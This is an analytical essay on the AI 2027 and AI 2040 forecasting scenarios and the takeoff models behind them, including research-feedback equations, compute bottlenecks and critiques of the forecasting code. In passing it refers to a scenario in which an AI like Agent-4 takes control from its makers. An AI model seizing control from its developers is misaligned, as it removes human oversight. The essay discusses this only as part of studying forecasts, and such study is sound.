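Writing a story period by period can produce a similar gap even without dramatic events. An author who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will tend to give each step its most likely duration. Suppose a takeoff has four steps, and each has a 40 percent chance of taking three months, a 30 percent chance of taking six and a 30 percent chance of taking nine. The author gives each step three months, so the story lasts a year. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four go that quickly is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. The most likely total,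 at 22 percent, is two years, which is also the median. The story is too short because three months is the shortest time a step can take as well as the most likely, and some of the four steps will probably take longer.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their most likely year overall, so they may not have made this mistake. Anyone who copies their method should still forecast the total time separately and compare it with the length of the story.

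### The year in the title

The authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo gave his own as 2028 and recalled Eli Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, gives AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge work a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction anyway. One accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year left, perhaps two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable because the team had always given probabilities spread over several years. The reader answered that 2027 had become the team's claim to fame, for better or worse, and suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on the front page. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the front page explaining that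 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a story about the future needs dates, and that critics would otherwise have mocked the authors for leaving them out. He also thinks that people who stop at the headline were never going to engage with the rest. This is a fair defence of dates inside the story but a poor one of a date in the title, which is the only part that people who never open the scenario will see. The authors could easily have added a subtitle with their medians.

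### The case for concreteness

AI 2027 is written as a story because its authors found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They say that writing out a full scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right.

*AI 2027* invited disagreement and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Alexander hoped it was detailed enough that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Taylor Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, because he thought the scenario was very inaccurate and wanted his own forecast on record.

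Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, dislikes vivid scenarios because they fix some assumptions in place, so any discussion has to happen within them, and because their detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He also thinks it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The AI Futures Project disagrees in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. While writing *AI 2040*, its second big scenario, the team often wrote up an idea that seemed good, then found that it contradicted another part and had to choose between the two.

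Both sides seem to be right. Writing out the details exposes contradictions that an abstract policy paper could hide. But many consistent stories are also unlikely, and fixing the contradictions removes the very details that might have made a reader doubt the scenario. The work that makes a scenario more useful to its authors therefore also makes it more persuasive to everyone else, whether or not it has become more probable.

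The project has proposed a similar exercise for policy, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Anyone with a plan for making advanced AI go well should write out how events would unfold if somebody adopted it, and see whether it works. One check is whether the plan needs a major actor to behave against its own incentives. A reader of the project's blog objected that governments often act on ego or whim. The project replied that failing the check would count against a plan but not rule it out, and that the plan's author could still argue that a particular leader would behave irrationally in the way required. Another reader wanted scenario writers to specify who would have the authority to pause AI development and who could overrule them.

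### AI 2040

The project applied this exercise to its own policy in *AI 2040*, which six authors released on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its announcement calls the main plan, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Plan A depends on working with China, an option that Marcus had complained *AI 2027* never considered.

The story starts much like *AI 2027*, with superintelligence due in 2030. The United States and China then agree to control the supply of AI chips together. They locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. Companies keep improving their models under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when they pause at roughly the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Researchers use these systems to try to make AI trustworthy. By then the economy is doubling about once a year, and only 8 percent of Americans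 have jobs. In 2040 people give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, even if that means trying to thwart America.

This time the authors gave odds for their scenario. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. They also estimated a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. These figures imply a 2 to 8 percent chance that the two countries make the deal and keep it in good order for a decade, which is roughly what the story requires. Rodriguez and Cox give a higher range of 5 to 20 percent, but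 for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate since publication, according to the notes to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the authors consider Plan D, a race at full speed, the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent.

Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. AI 2040 tests whether China would agree and whether either side could cheat, but it assumes a wise American president. It therefore tests whether the plan would work if America adopted it, but not whether America would adopt it. Its authors' odds suggest that they know this.

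### Forecast or recommendation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was a paid consultant on *AI 2040* and was asked to write up his remaining criticisms for the launch. In *Selective Optimism*, he calls the scenario an optimistic forecast. Such a forecast can show how the parts of a good future might fit together, but readers can't tell which parts its authors want, which they merely expect, and which they dislike but included for realism.

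Ngo's main example is the handover of power in 2040. It could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the best they think achievable, or the one they thought would persuade people. He would prefer a much slower handover, and he advised them to remove every date after the deal. Alexander's account suggests that Ngo was right, because it includes qualifications that readers couldn't infer from the title alone. He says that superintelligence arrives soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

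Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful assumptions from the realistic ones. In its answer to Krier, the project admitted that it wished it had done better and called the problem inherent to the format. It still prefers scenarios to ordinary policy papers, which can avoid making any real claim about the future.

The supplement helps, but most people will skip it and read only the story, as they will with the probabilities behind *AI 2027*. Authors could instead mark each major event in the story itself as a prediction, a hope or a plot convenience.

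### The race with China

Ngo's second criticism is that *AI 2040* treats a race between America and China as the natural state of affairs. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks this will make their leaders cautious. If influential writers keep describing a race, leaders may come to believe in one and act accordingly. Marcus had made a similar charge against *AI 2027*, which he thought would feed the worst fears of hawks on both sides and help AI companies raise money.

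Larsen answered that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race. Mowshowitz, who also dislikes the framing, thinks readers would have dismissed any scenario in which the two countries trusted each other. Neither reply rules out that a widely read story makes things worse, though Ngo and Marcus offer no evidence that it has. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards Ngo's position. In the late July interview with Rodriguez, he said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would slow China as well, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

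### Capabilities and their effects

Ngo's third criticism concerns takeoff itself. If someone had seen today's benchmark scores ten or twenty years ago, he argues, they would have expected a transformed world, perhaps with AIs in positions of great political power or with white-collar work devastated. By July 2026 neither had happened. He offers three possible explanations:

- Models rely more on memorisation than people do, so their test results suggest broader ability than they have.
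- Bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy limit what capable AI can achieve.
- The work of many capable AIs may fail to add up to lasting progress, as he thinks has happened with the work of many clever people in psychology.

He therefore expects AI to gain power gradually. In ten or twenty years, control over AI might matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does now. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but much slower than the takeoff the project warns about.

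Kokotajlo was sympathetic to much of the critique but rejected the charge that his team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He pointed out that he had been publishing predictions about AI's effects as well as its abilities since 2021. Some had been too high, notably those about AI-powered persuasion, but he said that AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth had both exceeded *AI 2027*'s predictions. He also argued that using AI inside AI companies to speed up research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

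Another participant in the discussion questioned whether there was a puzzle. Someone who knew that AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by mid-2026 might well have predicted roughly the $100 billion in revenue that coding tools now bring in. On this view, the surprise is that AI passed exams so early, and exams were never a good guide to economic effects.

Kokotajlo's point about research answers most of the objection. A research feedback loop can run inside a few AI companies while hospitals and law firms hardly change, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against such a loop. But his point doesn't answer Ngo's suggestion that the work of many capable AIs might not combine into much overall progress, because that problem could arise inside an AI company too.

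### What 2026 changed

Marcus's doubts about AI agents have held up poorly. He thought systems like Agent-1 would probably spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026. Alexander is not neutral, but Mowshowitz, who had no part in writing it, also calls its predictions remarkably accurate so far. The project's own grading, however, found progress slower than in the story. Its conditional forecast of November 2026 puts the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, which fits the story's date for Agent-4.

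Events that year also weakened the objection that governments would never take drastic action over AI. Mowshowitz says the American government's response to Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. He adds that the response included slowdowns, which fits Harms's view that surprises can delay AI.

Accurate early chapters are only modest evidence for the later ones. Many people who expect research to stall for lack of computing power or new ideas also expected coding agents to succeed, so the agents' success does little to favour the scenario over their view. Nothing in 2026 tested whether an AI like Agent-4 would take control from its makers. Events also cannot supply the probabilities that Marcus found missing, or show which parts of *AI 2040* are hopes.

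### Questions for any published scenario

Those gaps suggest what to ask of the next scenario. The table applies the questions to both of the project's stories.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a prediction or a recommendation? | A prediction | A recommendation, with predictions mixed in |
| How likely do the authors think it is? | No figure for the story as a whole | 3 to 15 percent for Plan A |
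| How does its date compare with the authors' own forecasts? | Earlier than their medians | Ten years later than they expect without a deal |
| Which details could change without affecting the main conclusion? | OpenBrain's lead and the exact months | The arrival of superintelligence straight after the handover |
| What must go as described? | AI becomes much better than people at AI research | America and China strike a deal and keep it |
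| How much detail do the alternatives get? | Two full endings, from roughly the same premises | Four other plans, in much less detail than Plan A |
| What would count against it, and by when? | Missed milestones, from mid-2025 onwards | No deal by about 2029 |

*AI 2040* describes Plan A in more detail than the other plans, which it leaves without definite endings, so a reader will find Plan A much easier to imagine. This favours Plan A, even though one of its authors said in a discussion of *AI 2040* that Plan S, an indefinite halt to AI development, might be even better.

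Both scenarios also leave out a future in which progress slows on its own. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that every path in *AI 2040* leads to superintelligence by 2040 unless people make a huge effort to stop it. He was unsure whether he lived in that world or in one where AI remains an ordinary technology, and reading both scenarios closely would not help him decide.

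## Building a takeoff model from stated assumptions

The research feedback loop could end in an explosion or in a natural slowdown, which *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* leave out. Writing the loop as an equation shows which numbers determine the outcome. Someone who disagrees with one of them can change it and see how much the forecast changes, without rewriting a scenario.

### The feedback equation

Economists have used equations like this one since the 1990s to describe how research improves a technology. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S halves the computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Let E be research effort. Then:

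growth rate of S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much added effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice the effort would make software improve twice as fast, but researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually lower. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52 percent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent unless effort rises.

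Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, so let E rise in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E, with the constant of proportion absorbed into c, gives:

growth rate of S = c · S^λ · S^(−β) = c · S^(λ−β)

If λ/β exceeds 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ/β is below 1, growth slows down. Either way, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

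### Speeding up and slowing down

If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.93, times as long as the last. With the same β and λ = 0.4, each doubling takes 2^0.1, or 1.07, times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one unit of time, and there is a third case in which research effort never grows.

| Doubling | AI research, λ = 0.6 | AI research, λ = 0.4 | Fixed effort |
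|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| Third | 0.87 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Tenth | 0.54 | 1.87 | 22.6 |
| All ten together | 7.5 | 13.9 | 74.8 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first takes four months, all ten take two and a half years with λ = 0.6 and a little over four and a half years with λ = 0.4. With fixed effort, they take about 25 years. A value of λ/β below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because software can still improve greatly within a few years if the first doublings are fast, even though each takes longer than the last.

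The first two cases would also be hard to tell apart at the start, because their second doublings differ by only 14 percent of the first doubling's length. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, points out that a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification.

Taken literally, the case with λ = 0.6 gives an impossible result. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 units of time, or about five years if the first doubling takes four months. Something that the equation leaves out has to slow or stop the doublings before then.

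### What the equation leaves out

One omission is a ceiling on how good software can get. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, includes one. It multiplies software's growth rate by the fraction of doublings left before the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, about a quarter of the doublings are left after the first ten. In the case with λ = 0.6, the growth rate would have doubled by then without a ceiling. The ceiling cuts that doubled rate to a quarter, so software would be improving at about half its original pace. GATE also limits the world's total computing power, because chips give off heat, but that limit is very far away.

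The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its models but has no model that can design its successor alone. Even if AI did 80 percent of the work instantly, people doing the other 20 percent at their usual speed would limit research to five times its current speed.

A similar limit applies if AI can improve only some of the software. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process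 too.

Hardware growth, by contrast, would speed up takeoff. The equation holds the number of chips fixed, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and companies can spend the revenue from more capable AI on more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

S measures software efficiency and does not directly measure what AI can do. AI might get much better at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, while improving slowly at law or management. To forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a modeller needs a further assumption about how gains in AI research carry over to other fields.

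### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built one of the first detailed models of the loop. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This interval therefore mostly covers the approach to human-level AI. He guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year.

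Davidson's main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. He guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then calculated how fast the world would cross that gap:

1. With human investment alone, effective compute would roughly triple each year, so the crossing would take eight years.
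2. A more careful treatment of human investment, with more of its bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years.
3. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cut it to five.
4. Drawing the uncertain inputs at random thousands of times, instead of using one best guess for each, gave a median of three years. Many of the draws had a smaller gap, or made AI research easier to automate than other work.

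Davidson published his intermediate results, so a critic can see that automation shortens takeoff by seven years in his best-guess case, and that the size of the gap, which he calls very uncertain, matters about as much. At the first step, a gap of 100,000 times would have taken ten years to cross instead of eight. His simulations ranged from 0.8 years at the tenth percentile to 12.5 at the ninetieth.

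Like Davidson's model, GATE relies on effective compute, but its feedback loop is different. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which grows the economy and makes more money available to invest. GATE's research equations use money as their input and don't count AI researchers separately. This makes GATE better suited to modeling a takeoff that spreads through the economy than one that happens inside a single company.

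The returns also depend on which input is measured. For software, Epoch starts from an estimate that λ/β is 1.25 for research labour, which is high enough for growth to speed up. But extra money doesn't buy a proportional amount of labour, so Epoch multiplies λ by 0.35, which lowers the ratio to about 0.44. Someone who expects companies to buy research labour by running more copies of an AI would want a much higher figure, and GATE's online version lets them enter one.

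GATE also requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to automate every task. The default, 10^36.5 operations, comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and the range is 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million. The model doesn't account for shortages of training data. It also assumes a single planner makes all investment decisions for the common good, so it can't show the effects of a race between companies.

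### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project based its December 2025 model on measurements of AI rather than comparisons with the brain. The model has three stages, separated by milestones.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons and relies on a guess about which horizon would amount to an AC. The group then adjusts the trend because spending and hiring may slow down, AI already helps with research, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last. Unlike the group's simpler time-horizon model of April 2025, this model counts computing power for experiments as an input, which by itself moved the date for automated coding back by about a year.

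The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the speed of takeoff depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

The AI Futures Project uses another form of the λ/β test. It asks whether, without more computing power or better coding, each doubling of AI's uplift to research would take less time than the last. With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling would take 20 percent longer. But doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent each took at most 70 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first if each is 20 percent longer than the last, and about three times as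 long if each is 30 percent shorter. So the same model, run by the same person, produces futures that two opposing stories might describe.

The model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his published forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacture, and because companies with plenty of AI labour might choose research that needs fewer experiments. Because he published both sets of figures, readers can see that 17 points of the three-year forecast come from his judgement.

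Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He also thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular parameters. A model with fewer parts can make such disputes easier to follow. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa describes a version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will be doing 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

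### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The assumption that E rises in proportion to S combines two separate claims: that better software makes AI more capable, and that more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues separate them. In their model, progress in AI software can keep accelerating without extra people or chips if

(return to research) × (effort gained from ability) × (ability gained from software) > 1

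The return to research, λ/β, can be estimated from past growth in software and research effort. When software improves at a steady rate, the benefit of growing effort offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take software and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which puts λ/β at about 1.

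They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 percent a point, but the economists think that a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Kwa argues from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that the gain is more than twofold, or at least 4 percent a point.

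This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average over that period, but an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have brought a 19 percent gain, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

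The threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows what each estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues would imply for the threshold, using their assumption that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly improvement in software | Implied λ/β | Effort each index point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (basic training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
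| 2.5-fold (basic training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (basic training) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 percent and the conclusion reverses. But that estimate is recent, and effort has probably been growing faster too, which would lower the ratio again. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

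Evidence from other fields doesn't settle whether λ/β is above or below 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. This shows only that β is above zero, so a fixed staff would make slower and slower progress. GATE's figure of 1.25 comes from areas such as computer vision and chess programs, and the best data were for a single chess program, Stockfish. Nobody outside the leading AI companies has equally good data on those companies' research.

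AI effort may also produce less progress than human effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest. A METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model is consistent with this comparison. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agent's results came from one run on one task, and better agents may achieve larger gains. Still, anyone who applies a value of λ from human research to AI should allow for the difference.

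### The dispute over computing power

The most contested assumption is that research effort can keep growing when the supply of chips does not. If AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments, the increase in research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The figures below come from a standard economic formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight at the start.

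| Can labour replace experiments? | Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily | 2 | 30-fold |
| To some extent | 1 | 10-fold |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2-fold |

In the last case, even unlimited labour could not raise effort more than twofold. E would soon stop rising with S, and each doubling of software would take longer than the one before, as it does with a fixed human staff.

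Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need about large models from small experiments.

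Some evidence suggests that better algorithms can't substitute for more chips. They have so far helped large models more than small ones, so a company with a fixed number of chips might find improvements that it could neither test nor use. OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, which suggests that it is hard to make progress without experiments.

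On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large models because they expected to have ever larger ones. If chips became scarce, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, as university laboratories already do. AI with better research taste would also learn more from each experiment.

Even with a severe bottleneck, software could keep improving at roughly its recent pace, though without an explosion. If effort can't grow faster than computing power, and computing power keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, effort can still grow roughly as fast as it has in recent years. Software progress would then slow only if growth in the supply of chips slowed, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster than before.

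The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side, so a forecaster should run the model with each side's elasticity and give each version a probability. Using an elasticity halfway between the two would produce a forecast that neither side believes.

### Data and judgement

A model's equations can make all its inputs look equally solid. The next table separates them.

| Assumption | Value | What it rests on |
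|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI's time horizon | METR's trend | Measurements, though nobody knows how long the trend will last |
| Horizon that amounts to an AC | Chosen by each forecaster | Judgement |
| Ability gained from better software | 4.5 index points per doubling | Data on computing power, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect |
| Return to research, λ/β | About 1 in Cunningham and colleagues, 1.25 for labour in GATE | Data, but patchy or from other areas of computing |
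| Effort gained from more capable AI | At most about 9 percent per point | Engineers' own estimates |
| How fast research taste improves | Varied between simulations | Judgement, guided by how fast AI passed through the human range at other skills |
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations in GATE | Judgement, guided by biology |
| Gap between 20 and 100 percent automation | 10,000-fold in Davidson's model | Judgement |
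| Ceiling on software | 10,000 or 100,000 times the 2025 level in GATE | Judgement |

GATE's documentation gives one default for the software ceiling in a table and another in the explanation. Epoch calls the figure highly speculative and allows values from 50 to 100,000,000. At the bottom of that range, the ceiling would stop software before it completed six doublings, whatever the value of λ/β.

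The best-measured inputs mostly describe past progress, while those that determine what happens once AI does the research rest largely on judgement. AI companies could improve some of these judgement-based inputs with fairly little effort. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, computing power is probably a serious bottleneck.

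## Testing a model before relying on it

Publishing a model's equations and code lets critics check them. The *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, came with about 300 lines of code. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes, corrected some of them and defended the rest of the model. Most of titotal's tests were simple enough that anyone who can run a short program could try them on another model.

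The supplement predicted when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The project later switched to an easier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's time horizons at an 80 percent success rate until they reach a target the forecaster chooses. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, while his co-forecaster chose a month and a half.

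Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time, and 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He gave 10 percent to growth in which each doubling takes longer. The model then added AI's help with research, which sped up growth in all three cases. Most of the dispute was about the superexponential case.

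### The disputed curve

*Timelines Forecast* describes this case in words but gives no equation. It also appeared as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which gives the rule that "each successive doubling takes 10% less time".

Let H0 be the starting horizon, T0 the length of the first doubling, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The first n doublings take

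t = T0 · [1 + (1−α) + (1−α)² + … + (1−α)^(n−1)] = T0 · [1 − (1−α)^n] / α

Rearranging gives (1−α)^n = 1 − αt/T0, so n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1−α). The horizon after n doublings is H0 · 2^n, which means that

H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero, which it reaches at t = T0/α. With the model's central values, T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. H0 doesn't appear in T0/α, so the starting horizon doesn't affect the date.

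| Months from the start | Doublings so far | Horizon (2,000 working hours a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 2.9 | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 7.2 | 38 hours |
| 36 | 15.3 | 5 years |
| 42 | 25.7 | 6,800 years |
| 45 | No limit | Infinite |

The model stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the forecaster's target, so the absurd values near the end don't affect the forecast directly. The curve reaches Lifland's ten-year target after 37 months, not counting any help from AI with research.

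### Running the code

A tester should first run the code and compare what it does with what the authors wrote. titotal found several differences.

The supplement's second method began by estimating when AI would reach the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The supplement included a curve fitted to past scores, which put this between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by hand, and Lifland's ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) that the curve had informed those dates, and they clarified the text.

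A graph that the project used to compare new AI models with its forecast did not come from its forecasting model either. Lifland had meant to draw a simplified curve in which each doubling took 15 percent less time than the last, instead of the 10 percent used in the forecasting model. The project later found that a bug had distorted this curve. It apologised, but pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than typical runs of the forecasting model, so the comparisons had understated how well new results fitted the forecast.

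The most consequential mistake concerned how much AI speeds up research. In the simulation, AI multiplies research speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had intended to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Simulated research was therefore more than 60 percent too fast by the halfway point.

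Correcting this error alone delayed the median by nine months. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections and improvements prompted by critiques from titotal and Peter Johnson, plus a few of the project's own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

Running code will not reveal a mistaken idea that the programmer has implemented correctly. Lifland described one such mistake in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast, which ignores that new ideas get harder to find. The rebuilt model of December 2025 accounts for this. The AI Futures Project reported that the new model puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one,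 largely because AI speeds up research less before that point.

These problems were still there at publication partly because few people had looked for them. Lifland recalled that the timelines model got perhaps 5 percent as much work as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers read the model's write-up.

### Changing one input at a time

The next test is sensitivity analysis, which means changing each input to see how much the answer changes. The simulation drew T0 at random, with 80 percent of the draws between 2.5 and 9 months, but kept α at 0.1 in every superexponential run. Lifland told AXRP that 0.1 had simply seemed roughly reasonable. Because the horizon becomes infinite after T0/α months, halving α delays that date as much as doubling T0. The table gives the number of months until the horizon becomes infinite.

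| | T0 = 2.5 months | T0 = 4.5 months | T0 = 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 50 | 90 | 180 |
| α = 0.10 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| α = 0.15 | 17 | 30 | 60 |

The simulation covered only the middle row, but Lifland gave α a range in his next version. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that adding uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely, so it doesn't necessarily make a forecast more cautious about short timelines.

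Mowshowitz also argued that modellers need to justify a choice only if it affects the result. This is a good way to save effort, but modellers have to test a wide enough range to know whether a choice matters. For RE-Bench, the authors assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, and they reported that raising or lowering this ceiling by 0.25 didn't change the forecast much. But AI only had to reach 1.5, which was below all the ceilings they tried. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. The authors had reasons for thinking so low a ceiling unlikely, but readers should know that they excluded this possibility by judgement and not because of the fitted data.

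A tester can also switch off whole parts of a model. When titotal removed AI's help with research from Lifland's version of the second method, the median forecast became four years later. Skeptics of the forecast could see from this that the research speed-up was worth disputing.

Changing one input at a time can still mislead, because the effect of one input may depend on another. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, a horizon of a month and a half arrives after nearly four years and a horizon of ten years after just over six. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they arrive after 29 and 37 months. The two forecasters' disagreement about the target therefore changes the arrival date by more than two years in the first case and by eight months in the second.

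### Changing the form of the curve

Varying α tests steeper and shallower versions of the superexponential curve, but it doesn't address structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether this is the right kind of curve. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. One was the disputed curve with α at about 8 percent. The other also accelerated, but never became infinite. They fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

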